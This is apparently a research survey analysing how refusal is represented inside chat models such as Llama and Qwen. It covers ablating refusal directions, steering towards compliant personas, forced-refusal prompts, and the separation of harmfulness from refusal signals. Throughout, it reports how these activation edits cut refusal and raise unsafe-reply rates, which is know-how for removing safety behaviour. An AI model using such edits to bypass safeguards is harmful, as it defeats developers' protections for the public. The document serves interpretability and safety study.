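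Llama-2 may have a second mechanism for refusing harmful requests, which the safety prompt switches on. Other work makes this plausible, although none of it tests this prompt. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its refusal of harmful requests only from 71% to 59%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal and concludes that they share a substantial common component but not one identical direction. However, removing a direction built from prompts of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Refusing because a system prompt says to could be another kind of refusal that only partly shares the safety direction.

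Llama-2 may also be following the system prompt's instruction to refuse, as it would follow an instruction to write formally or play a character. On this explanation, the edit removed Llama-2's trained tendency to refuse but left its ability to follow system prompts. This would account for the difference between the families if Qwen 7B and 14B follow system prompts less well, and it fits the behaviour of Orca-2 and OpenChat. It needs the fewest new assumptions of the three explanations, but the compliance rates don't rule out the other two.

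The refusal direction may also change with the prompt. Llama-2 could represent refusal along one vector without a system prompt and along a somewhat different one with it, so removing the first would leave part of the second. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of $s$, the remaining part is $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times as long as the second vector, which is about a third at a similarity of 0.94 and 60% at 0.8.

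These numbers need a baseline, because refusal directions vary somewhat with the prompts used to extract them. *RAS* (2026) computed refusal directions for a Llama model from five different sets of prompts and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A similarity near 0.94 between directions extracted with and without the safety prompt would therefore be ordinary variation, while a much lower one would be evidence that the direction had changed. Siu and colleagues found that difference-in-means extraction is not robust when every training prompt includes an order to refuse everything, but Llama-2's default prompt is much milder. More generally, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns that some steering vectors may work only because of incidental features of the prompt template.

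A system prompt can also act partly through the refusal direction and mostly outside it, which would make these explanations harder to separate. Zhong and Li report a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between the refusal direction and a persona vector that works against refusal. Removing the refusal direction would remove only about 3% of the persona vector's squared length in Llama and 8% in Qwen. A safety prompt's effect might survive the edit in the same way.

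### Telling them apart

The most useful test would be to repeat the extraction in Llama-2 with its safety prompt in place. If the prompt had moved refusal to a new direction, removing that direction alone should raise compliance to about the level seen when the original direction is removed without the prompt. If the prompt had instead added a second route to refusal, compliance should rise only when both directions are removed, because removing the new one alone would leave the original intact.

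General instruction-following could produce either pattern, since a model may also represent harmful and harmless requests differently when determining whether an instruction applies. This can be tested separately using harmless requests, with a system prompt that tells the model to decline all questions about cooking. If edited Llama-2 declines them as often as the intact model does, it can still follow instructions to refuse, which could be enough to explain its refusals of harmful requests. If the intact model declines and the edited one answers, instructed refusals depend on the removed direction, and general instruction-following becomes a much less likely explanation.

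The cooking test would help with Qwen too. If the intact Qwen 7B ignored the instruction, that would confirm that it follows system prompts poorly, and its steady compliance rates would then be weak evidence about refusal. If it followed the instruction until researchers removed the refusal direction, that direction would mediate instructed refusals as well as trained ones in Qwen, and the two families would differ in how they refuse.

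Researchers could also count how often the edited Llama-2 refuses harmless requests under its default prompt. If it refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, the prompt would be making refusal more likely regardless of the request. If it still refused mainly harmful requests, the model must represent harm somewhere outside the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed.

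## Directions extracted under a forced-refusal prompt or a persona

In their Llama-2 and Qwen experiments, including the test with 12 system prompts, Arditi and colleagues changed the system prompt only after extracting the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt with an instruction to refuse everything during extraction. Zhong and Li kept the system prompt fixed but added a vector that makes the model behave like a more compliant character. The last two studies bear on whether such changes alter the refusal direction or only its effect on the reply.

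### How COSMIC selects a direction

COSMIC, the method of Siu and colleagues, starts from the same kind of candidates as the original search: one difference-in-means vector for each layer and each of the last five tokens. It scores them by comparing activations instead of looking for particular opening words:

1. It compares harmful and harmless training prompts at every layer and keeps the 10% of layers where their activations have the lowest cosine similarity.
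2. For each candidate, it adds the vector while the model processes harmless validation prompts and ablates it while the model processes harmful ones. It records the activations at the first token of the reply, in the layers from step 1.
3. It averages these activations over prompts and compares them with the averages from runs without any intervention.

$$\mathrm{score}(i,l)=\cos(\bar{\mathbf a}_{+},\bar{\mathbf b})+\cos(\bar{\mathbf a},\bar{\mathbf b}_{-})$$

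Here $\bar{\mathbf a}$ and $\bar{\mathbf b}$ are the ordinary averages for harmless and harmful prompts, $\bar{\mathbf a}_{+}$ is the harmless average with the vector added, and $\bar{\mathbf b}_{-}$ is the harmful average with it ablated. A high score means that adding the vector makes harmless prompts resemble harmful ones inside the model, and ablating it makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones.

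COSMIC keeps the original search's filters for late layers and side effects, and adds one for position −1. In Llama-3.1 70B, the similarity for candidates from the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but for position −1 it rose again in later layers. Siu and colleagues attribute this rise to position −1 being right next to the token where they measure. They therefore discard candidates from that position in layers beyond those where the others typically peak.

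The method depends somewhat on the model's outputs, although the paper describes it as entirely independent of them. The side-effects filter uses next-token probabilities. The activations at the first token of the reply also depend on what that token is, so part of the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts may only reflect that refusals start with "I".

On ordinary prompts with standard ablation and addition, COSMIC and the refusal-token search select directions at most one layer apart in all seven models where they can be compared. They select different positions in three of those models.

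### An order to refuse everything

Siu and colleagues stress-tested COSMIC with a system prompt that tells the model to answer every message with "I can't fulfill that request". In one setting, they added it only to the validation prompts, so it could affect which candidate direction COSMIC selected but not the candidates themselves. In the other, they also added it to the training prompts, which changed the candidates. In both settings, they tested the selected direction without this system prompt, on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts.

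The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply after ablation, according to the classifier Llama Guard 3. The position and layer of the selected vector are in brackets. ACE is the variant that sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts.

| Model | Ablation, order in validation only | Ablation, order in training too | ACE, order in validation only | ACE, order in training too |
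|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83% (−5, 25) | 78% (−5, 25) | 78% (−1, 32) | 76% (−4, 30) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63% (−5, 10) | 84% (−1, 11) | 84% (−2, 14) | 43% (−5, 10) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% (−5, 58) | 17% (−5, 58) | 57% (−1, 57) | 19% (−1, 51) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% (−1, 15) | 55% (−3, 15) | 81% (−4, 19) | 48% (−3, 16) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% (−5, 0) | 5% (−5, 30) | 53% (−2, 21) | 2% (−4, 25) |
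| Gemma 2 9B | 46% (−2, 23) | 38% (−5, 18) | 78% (−2, 24) | 11% (−5, 16) |

When the order to refuse was added only to the validation prompts, COSMIC selected the same position and layer as without it in 10 of 12 cases, and the percentages changed by at most two points. This shows that the order has little effect on COSMIC's scoring. The test doesn't measure how the order affects the refusal direction at a given position and layer, because that vector is computed from the training prompts, which were unchanged.

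One result is hard to reconcile with this. In Llama-3.1 70B, COSMIC selected the same vector with and without the order, so a change in selection can't explain why adding that vector made the model refuse 46% of harmless prompts in one case and 70% in the other.

Siu and colleagues say that the refusal-token search fails under the forced-refusal prompt, but give no scores. Their reasoning is sound. If the model already refuses harmless prompts, every candidate that leaves those refusals in place passes the test for inducing refusal, and the bypass score measures whether ablation can overcome an instruction to recite a sentence. The side-effects filter could cause trouble for both methods. If ablating a direction frees the model from the instruction, it would also change the model's next token on harmless prompts, so the filter might discard that direction.

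In Qwen2.5 72B, the two ablation settings used the same position and layer, so the vectors differ only in whether the training prompts contained the order to refuse. Including the order lowered the unsafe rate from 89% to 17%. Ablation ignores a vector's length, so the order must have changed the vector's direction, which a constant shift in the activations could not do.

In the same comparison for Llama-3.1 70B, at position −5, layer 25, the rate fell only from 83% to 78%. The model was told to refuse both sets of training prompts, so the contrast between them could no longer reflect a difference in the reply. It still yielded a direction that controls refusal about as well as the ordinary one. Siu and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two vectors, which would show how similar they are. In most of the other comparisons, the position or layer changed along with the vector, so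 the cause of the drop is unclear.

In eight of 12 cases, COSMIC also picked a position closer to the user's text than it had with ordinary prompts, and in two it picked one closer to the reply. We'd expect this if the tokens just before the reply differ less when every reply is the same. But the 12 cases come from only six models, so the pattern could easily be chance.

Gemma 2 has no system role, so Siu and colleagues put the order at the start of the user's message. Both Gemma models lost most of the ACE effect when the training prompts included the order, but Qwen2.5 72B also lost much of it, even though its order was in a system turn. Putting the order in the user's message for all six models would show whether placement matters. The order would also have replaced the Qwen models' default system prompt, which may be another difference between them and Llama.

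The direction selected for Gemma 2 27B at layer 0 probably isn't a refusal direction. Siu and colleagues read activations at the input of each layer, and at the first layer's input, the activations at the template tokens are the same for every request. The difference-in-means vector there should therefore be zero, apart from rounding error. An intervention that does nothing scores twice the ordinary similarity between harmful and harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues describe that similarity as abnormally high in this model, so an intervention with no effect may have outscored every real candidate.

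### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li extracted the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing harmful and harmless prompts at the last prompt token. They used the same helpful-assistant system prompt throughout.

The persona vector comes from a different contrast, between eight system prompts that told the model to answer openly and eight that told it to withhold information. Each prompt was combined with 15 questions, and the replies were filtered for quality. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last prompt token. Adding it at layer 20 steers the model towards the compliant persona.

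The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful prompts that each model refused, based on refusal phrases in the first 500 characters of its reply. Every row after the first includes the persona vector at layer 20.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector only | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
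| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful replies. In steered Llama, 42.2% of replies were harmful according to at least one of two classifiers, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li call the latter group degenerate, but that label may be too narrow, because 25.9% of unsteered Qwen's replies also fall into it. Some of those Qwen replies may be polite refusals that the phrase list misses. All 50 harmless prompts still received coherent answers under steering.

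Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but that the persona stops it from reaching the reply. That the model still computes refusal follows from the design, because they add the persona vector at layer 20, where it can't change any refusal signal in earlier layers while the model reads the prompt. They also didn't extract the refusal direction again with the persona active, so the study doesn't test whether the direction changes in later layers.

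They added the vector at layer 20, which affects how to read the removals. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 comes too early to undo the addition, so its failure is not very informative. Removing it at layer 20 takes the vector out as soon as it is added, so we'd expect refusal to return to normal. The removal at layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers have processed the vector by then. In Llama, removal reversed most of the effect at layer 22 but only about half at layer 24. Removing the random direction did nothing, which makes it a good control.

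The failed attempt to restore refusal from layer 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of those Llama replies as unsafe, but they averaged only 0.01 on a separate judge's 0-to-3 scale for harmful detail, so many of them were probably broken text. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may itself cause a failure, and they base their main claim on the experiments that removed it.

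Zhong and Li also argue that the persona vector doesn't cancel the refusal signal, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. But cosine doesn't account for length. At Llama's cosine of −0.18, a persona vector five times as long as the usual gap between harmful and harmless activations would cancel 90% of that gap. Cancellation would also explain why removing the persona direction restored refusal. To test for it, researchers could remove the persona vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector. If refusal still fell, cancellation would not be the explanation. For now, the evidence fits the conference page's wording, that personas "can condition refusal", better than the claim that a persona gates it.

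"Persona" may also be too broad a name for the vector. Several of the system prompts used to extract it tell the model to refuse, so it partly captures the difference between instructions to answer and instructions to refuse. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is low, which suggests that these two models represent instructed refusal mostly separately from their refusal of harmful requests. That would fit the idea that edited Llama-2 was following its safety prompt as an ordinary instruction, although neither of these models is Llama-2.

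Zhong and Li also compared both directions with an "assistant axis", which contrasts a model's default assistant character with other roles. They followed the method of *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which maps many character types in activation space. The refusal direction had a cosine of only −0.12 with this axis in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, so refusal in these models is not the same as acting as the default assistant.

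### Does a written persona act the same way?

The persona vector came from system prompts, so a written persona of the same kind probably adds something like it at the last prompt token. But the written text also stays in the context, where attention can draw on it in every layer and at every new token, and it could change how the model processes the request well before layer 20. Zhong and Li used the same helpful-assistant prompt in all their safety tests, so they didn't compare the vector with a written persona.

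Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared putting a persona in the system prompt with steering the model towards it in *Persona Non Grata*, using personas built from five standard personality traits and about 380 harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, 17% of replies were unsafe with the system prompt and 62% with steering. In the other models, the system prompt led to more unsafe replies than steering did, with 32% against 11% in Gemma 3 27B, 25% against 9% in Qwen3.5 9B, and 29% against 4% in Qwen3.5 27B.

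In Llama, a conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest as a system prompt, with 3.7% unsafe replies, but the least safe under steering, with 81.8%. This reversal remained when Li and colleagues matched how strongly the two methods expressed the persona on harmless prompts. In layers they considered important for safety, two ways of writing the persona into the prompt produced similar activations, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, while activations from steering and prompting had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20.

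This is good evidence against treating the two methods as interchangeable, but it doesn't apply directly to Zhong and Li's vector, because Li and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of sentences, not system prompts, and added them across layers 8 to 15. Some of the effect in Llama may also have little to do with personality. The neutral prompt gave about 3% unsafe replies, while steering towards high extraversion gave 48% and steering towards low extraversion gave 63%. One vector is the exact negative of the other, so the two should have had opposite effects if refusal depended linearly on the trait.

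*Who's asking?* also compares prompting with steering, but for the persona a model attributes to its user. Steering was significantly more effective than prompting at bypassing refusal. Harmful content could remain in the hidden representations even when the replies were safe. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that user personas occupy low-dimensional subspaces. If a model's own persona also spans several dimensions, removing a single vector may leave part of it behind.

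*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on personas written into the prompt. It extracts the direction that a role-play text adds to a harmful prompt. This persona direction was distinct from the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.30 between them in the main analysis. The cosine was negative in every non-transformer model tested and positive in the transformers. Zhong and Li found negative cosines in two transformers, so their persona vector is probably not equivalent to the role-play direction.

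Removing the persona was also less effective when the persona was in the text. Suppressing its direction left the attack's success rate at 79.5%, while also strengthening the refusal direction lowered the rate to 17.5%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* explains that the model keeps rebuilding the persona from the context as it writes. A vector added at one layer has no text to be rebuilt from, which may be why Zhong and Li could restore refusal with a single removal.

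Researchers could test whether a written persona changes the refusal direction by extracting the direction once with the persona in the system prompt and once with a neutral prompt of similar length, at the same layer and token. If the two vectors were nearly parallel but harmful requests produced a smaller component along them with the persona, the persona would be weakening the signal. If the vectors were nearly parallel and the component was unchanged, but the model still refused less, the persona would be acting after that layer. The same comparison would work for system prompts that describe tools.

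## Harmfulness at the last instruction token, refusal at the last prompt token

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last instruction token with those at the last prompt token in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. These positions are only a few tokens apart, and the model has read the whole request by the time it reaches either.

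Zhao and colleagues argue that models represent whether a request is harmful at the last instruction token, and whether to refuse it at the last prompt token. If they are right, studies that look only at the last prompt token may mistake a signal about refusal for one about harm.

The exact last prompt tokens that Zhao and colleagues used are slightly uncertain. The Qwen2 template they print ends at "assistant", without the line break that follows in Qwen's own format, and their Llama-3 template ends in one line break instead of two. The printed templates may only be simplified, but if the code used the same text, their last prompt tokens differ from the ones Arditi and colleagues read.

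### Refusal without the post-instruction tokens

Zhao and colleagues first measured how deleting everything after the instruction changes whether a model refuses. They gave each model requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, first in the full template and then with that text deleted. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Refusal with post-instruction tokens | Refusal without them | Change |
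|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | −14.7 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | −37.1 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | −16.7 points |

Llama-2 and Qwen2 still refused more than 80% of the requests without the post-instruction tokens, so the results don't fully support Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models may not form a refusal signal until they have read those tokens.

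It's also unclear how much of the drop in refusals is compliance. A prompt that stops at the user's last word lacks the template tokens that came before every reply in chat training. The model may therefore continue the user's message, or it may produce the end-of-turn marker itself, which would result in an empty reply if the software stops at that marker. Neither output contains a refusal phrase, so both would count as non-refusals even though the model hasn't agreed to anything.

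Continuations are probably not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues print two outputs that Llama-2 gave without the post-instruction tokens, and both reply to the request rather than continue it. In one, the model treats a request about manipulating people as a request about stage magic, so it neither refuses nor clearly complies. Two examples from one model can't show how common each kind of output is, and neither comes from Llama-3, which had the largest drop.

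A simple control would be to delete the same tokens from harmless requests and count how often the model still answers. If it nearly always answered, continuations and empty replies would be rare, and most of the drop in refusals for harmful requests would be a real loss of refusal.

### Which group the exceptions resemble

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harm and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Many of the refused harmless requests contain an alarming word, such as "strangle" in a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

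At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless requests. They then scored each exception by comparing its activation $h^l$ with the two averages:

$$s^l(h^l)=\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\big)$$

A positive score means the exception is closer to the refused harmful requests, and a negative score means it is closer to the accepted harmless requests. The table shows the average score for each group of exceptions.

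| Exceptions | At the last instruction token | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

At the last instruction token, the exceptions resemble requests that match them in harmfulness, while at the last prompt token they resemble requests that got the same response. The grouping by response appears in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

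Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at the two tokens before the last instruction token and at every post-instruction token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

Individual requests vary a lot around these averages. Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier, Latent Guard, which averages the score at the last instruction token over all layers and labels a request harmful if the result is positive. It correctly labelled 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The rest looked more like harmless requests. It did better on harmless requests that the models refused, correctly labelling 100.0% for Llama-2, 78.5% for Llama-3 and 91.6% for Qwen2.

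The choice of requests may also explain part of the reversal. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in those two sets, so Zhao and colleagues also looked for accepted harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which has some categories that models often answer. Judging by their appendix, for the last instruction token they counted a request as accepted if the model accepted it without the post-instruction tokens. Many AdvBench requests meet that condition.

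If so, the accepted harmful requests could come largely from AdvBench at one position and from SORRY-Bench at the other, and would change groups partly because the requests themselves differ. The refused harmless requests don't seem to have this problem, because they all came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions designed to trigger mistaken refusals. Their reversal is therefore the stronger result.

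However, a refused harmless request may resemble harmful ones at the last prompt token because the model has by then mistaken it for a harmful one. The later position would then carry an incorrect judgement of harm. Clustering can't distinguish this from a decision to refuse, so Zhao and colleagues turned to interventions.

### Two directions that both cause refusal

The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last prompt token. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse them. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer nine, with 94% refusals, and the refusal direction at layer eleven, with 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than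 the refusal direction did.

The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues call this low because activations for refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those for accepted requests −0.14. The 0.1 is also very low compared with the mean similarity of 0.94 that *RAS* found between refusal directions from different prompt sets. That is a better baseline because it compares directions with each other, rather than single activations with a direction, although it comes from another Llama model.

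An average over layers can be misleading, though. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) measured the similarity between the two directions at each layer of Llama-3.1 8B, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. The similarity peaked around layer 12, where they describe the directions as tightly coupled, and fell in layers 20 to 28. By layer 27 the directions were almost perpendicular.

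The best steering layers in Llama-3, nine and eleven, are close to that peak. Llama-3.1 is a later model, so its layers may not correspond exactly to Llama-3's. Still, the two vectors that caused refusal in Llama-3 may have been much more alike than the Llama-2 average suggests, which could be why both worked. Measuring the cosine similarity between them at the steering layers would help settle this.

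Two directions can have a low cosine at one layer and still have related effects, because later layers can turn one into the other. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed harm vectors for 11 categories at the last instruction token. They removed each vector's component along a general harmfulness vector, leaving a remainder perpendicular to it. When they added these remainders at one layer, activations in later layers usually became more similar to the general harmfulness vector, and by more than when they added random perpendicular vectors.

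### A question that reverses the reply

The harmfulness and refusal directions both cause refusal, so ordinary requests can't show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a reply-inversion task, in which the prompt states what the user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the harmfulness direction should then favour "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction should favour "No".

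The results in Qwen2 fit this prediction:

- For harmless requests, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".
- For harmful requests, the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

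Llama-3 gave consistent results with a differently worded question. Zhao and colleagues adapted the wording because the models sometimes answered the request inside the question instead of the question itself.

This is the best evidence in the study that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. A vector that only made negative replies more likely couldn't produce "Certainly" here, though it could explain the refusals of ordinary requests. The vector is also unlikely to be just disrupting the model in general, because adding it to harmless requests and subtracting it from harmful ones moved the answers in opposite directions.

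The comparison with the refusal direction is weaker because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the post-instruction tokens, because it had little effect when added only before the question.

That failed attempt is the fairer comparison because both vectors act on the same tokens, and only the harmfulness direction changes the answers. Zhao and colleagues also took vectors from several positions and added them all before the question. The vector from the last instruction token had the strongest effect in both Qwen2 and Llama-3.

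These tests are good evidence that the vectors differ, but they don't show that the refusal direction contains no information about harm, because a vector read at a template token may not work at instruction tokens even if it represents the same thing. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce affirmative answers. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an effect on the wording of the reply, but the task doesn't rule out a small effect on the model's judgement too. Adding the harmfulness direction to every token would complete the comparison. If the model still answered "Certainly", the choice of tokens could not explain the difference between the two directions.

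Park and colleagues found a similar separation in Qwen2.5 7B. Their remainder vector for hate, harassment and violence increased "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The vector for illegal activity increased "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. A vector that makes a request seem more harmful therefore doesn't always make the model more likely to refuse it.

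### The token that ends the request

Harmful and harmless requests often end in different tokens, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect punctuation. Chang and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by computing a harm direction at the last instruction token in one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. For each model they used 256 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar sets, and 256 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The small sample that Arditi and colleagues print shows the same tendency.

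They then projected each test prompt onto the harm direction at layer 13, which gives one number $p_j$ per prompt, and measured how much of the variation between prompts the final token explains. The usual formula for this share is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar p_k-\bar p)^2}{\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all prompts and $\bar p_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts that end in token $k$. At a value of 1, knowing the final token is enough to predict the projection exactly.

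The final token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in 71 of the 75 runs, and only 3% to 5% in the other four. Chang and colleagues noticed this split after seeing the data, and decided not to use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

These models may still respond to harm despite the high figures. If the test prompts were all harmful, as in the study's main analysis, they varied little in harm, so the final token would explain more of the variance than it would in a mixed set. Chang and colleagues also found a consistent signal after subtracting the average for each final token. In 21 of the 25 sets of pretraining data, the remaining projections had a mean correlation of 0.74 between models from separate runs on the same data, about as high as for the refusal direction. This signal could reflect harm, topic or length.

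Measuring at the last prompt token only partly avoids the problem. At that position, the request's final token still explained between 19% and 57% of the variance in projections onto the refusal direction. Attention may have carried forward information about how the request ended, or about content that tends to go with that ending.

### What the clustering test may have picked up

Zhao and colleagues also used AdvBench and Alpaca, so their harmful and harmless requests probably differ in their endings too. The size of the difference is unknown because they used JailbreakBench and XSTest as well.

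Punctuation could account for part of the clustering result. Zhao and colleagues print two refused XSTest questions, and both end in a question mark. If the two averages at the last instruction token differed mainly in punctuation, these questions would fall closer to the harmless requests whether or not the model represented them as harmless.

The results at neighbouring positions also fit this explanation. If a harmful request ends in a word and a harmless one in a full stop, both have a word one token earlier and the same template token one token later. The clearest grouping by harm appeared only at the position in between, where punctuation differs most. This is suggestive at most, because a judgement of harm that becomes clear only at the end of the request could produce a similar pattern.

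If many of the accepted harmful requests ended in a full stop and still fell closer to the refused harmful requests, punctuation would not explain the grouping. Counting the endings in each group would be an easy way to check.

The same concern applies to Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result. They fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests, and the harm score at the last instruction token hardly changed. They conclude that the model's internal belief about harm survived the training. But the score would also stay the same if it mostly reflected the final token, because fine-tuning doesn't change how the requests end.

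Latent Guard's results on unfamiliar text also suggest that the score measures more than harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, it caught only 34.0% of unsafe prompts with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama-3. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples they averaged. Differences in punctuation could be part of the same problem.

### Does the problem carry over to larger models?

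The difference in endings comes from the datasets, so it affects the input of models of any size. Its effect on the harmfulness direction depends on the model. Each of the four unusual runs had two sibling runs, with the same data and safety training, in which the final token explained almost everything. Because the result can change this much between runs of one recipe, we can't assume that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters behave like the majority or like the exceptions.

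The reply-inversion results are strong evidence that the harmfulness direction in Qwen2 and Llama-3 encodes more than punctuation. Steering with a vector that only represented "this request ends in a word" should not make the model say that the request could cause harm. But the direction might combine a small component related to harm, which produces the steering effect, with a larger one related to the final token, which dominates the clustering.

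Such a mixture would also lower the cosine with the refusal direction. Suppose 90% of the harmfulness direction's squared length came from the final token and was perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the overall cosine were 0.1, the cosine between the remaining part and the refusal direction would be about 0.32. These two would still be different, but less so than the overall cosine suggests.

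Some evidence from Qwen2 counts against such an extreme mixture. Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harm, and the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with the others. The average for the refusal direction was 0.89. If requests in every category end in much the same way, a large final-token component would be common to all the harmfulness directions and make them more alike. A shared component could then make up no more than about 60% of their squared length, unless the remaining parts point in opposing directions.

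Park and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence from larger models. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts closely matched in topic and sentence form. In all 11 pairs that they print, both prompts end in the same punctuation mark. Vectors from these pairs still changed the models' answers about harm, and the categories with the largest effects were similar across models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97).

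Information about harm at the last instruction token can therefore affect these models even when the final punctuation doesn't differ. But Park and colleagues tested the category remainders instead of the general vector, so their study doesn't show how much of Zhao and colleagues' original direction depends on the final token. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still occurred together in the data they used to compute the vectors.

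Researchers could test whether punctuation affected the original direction by ending every request with the same punctuation mark, extracting the direction again and comparing the two. If they were nearly parallel, punctuation would have mattered little. If they differed but the new direction still changed "No" to "Certainly", the model would represent harm at that position, but the original direction would have been a poor measure of it.

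## The tokens between instruction and reply as the place of the safety decision

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the instruction with the last token before the reply. Leong and colleagues looked at the whole stretch between those two tokens. They argue that chat models rely too heavily on information gathered at the post-instruction tokens when they begin to refuse or comply, and call this template-anchored safety alignment.

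If a model computes whether to refuse at the post-instruction tokens, changing the chat template replaces the tokens where that happens, and findings about refusal may not hold under the new template. They are more likely to hold if the model makes the decision during the instruction and the post-instruction tokens only pass it on.

### Attention from the last prompt token

Leong and colleagues studied six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They paired harmful instructions from JailbreakBench with harmless ones from a cleaned version of Alpaca, matched for length. The matching matters because they sum attention over whole regions of the prompt, and a longer instruction could receive more attention simply by having more tokens.

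Each attention block contains many heads, which read from earlier positions independently of one another. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $A_{T,i}$ be the share of attention that the last prompt token, at position $T$, gives to position $i$. The attention shift for a region $R$ is the average difference between the harmful (−) and harmless (+) members of $N$ pairs:

$$\delta_R(l,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i\in R}\Big(A^{l,h,j,-}_{T,i}-A^{l,h,j,+}_{T,i}\Big)$$

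A positive value means that the head attends more to the region when the request is harmful. Across heads, the shifts had a longer positive tail for the template region and a longer negative tail for the instruction. Some heads therefore shift much of their attention from the instruction to the template when a request is harmful. In layer 17 of Llama-3 8B, for example, head 21 focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but on the word "assistant" in the header after a harmful one.

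Llama-2 behaved differently, so Leong and colleagues compared its average shifts with those of Llama-3.

| Region | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the instruction | +0.153 | +0.005 |
| of which the first token | +0.150 | +0.0003 |
| Instruction | −0.178 | −0.050 |
| Template region | +0.025 | +0.045 |

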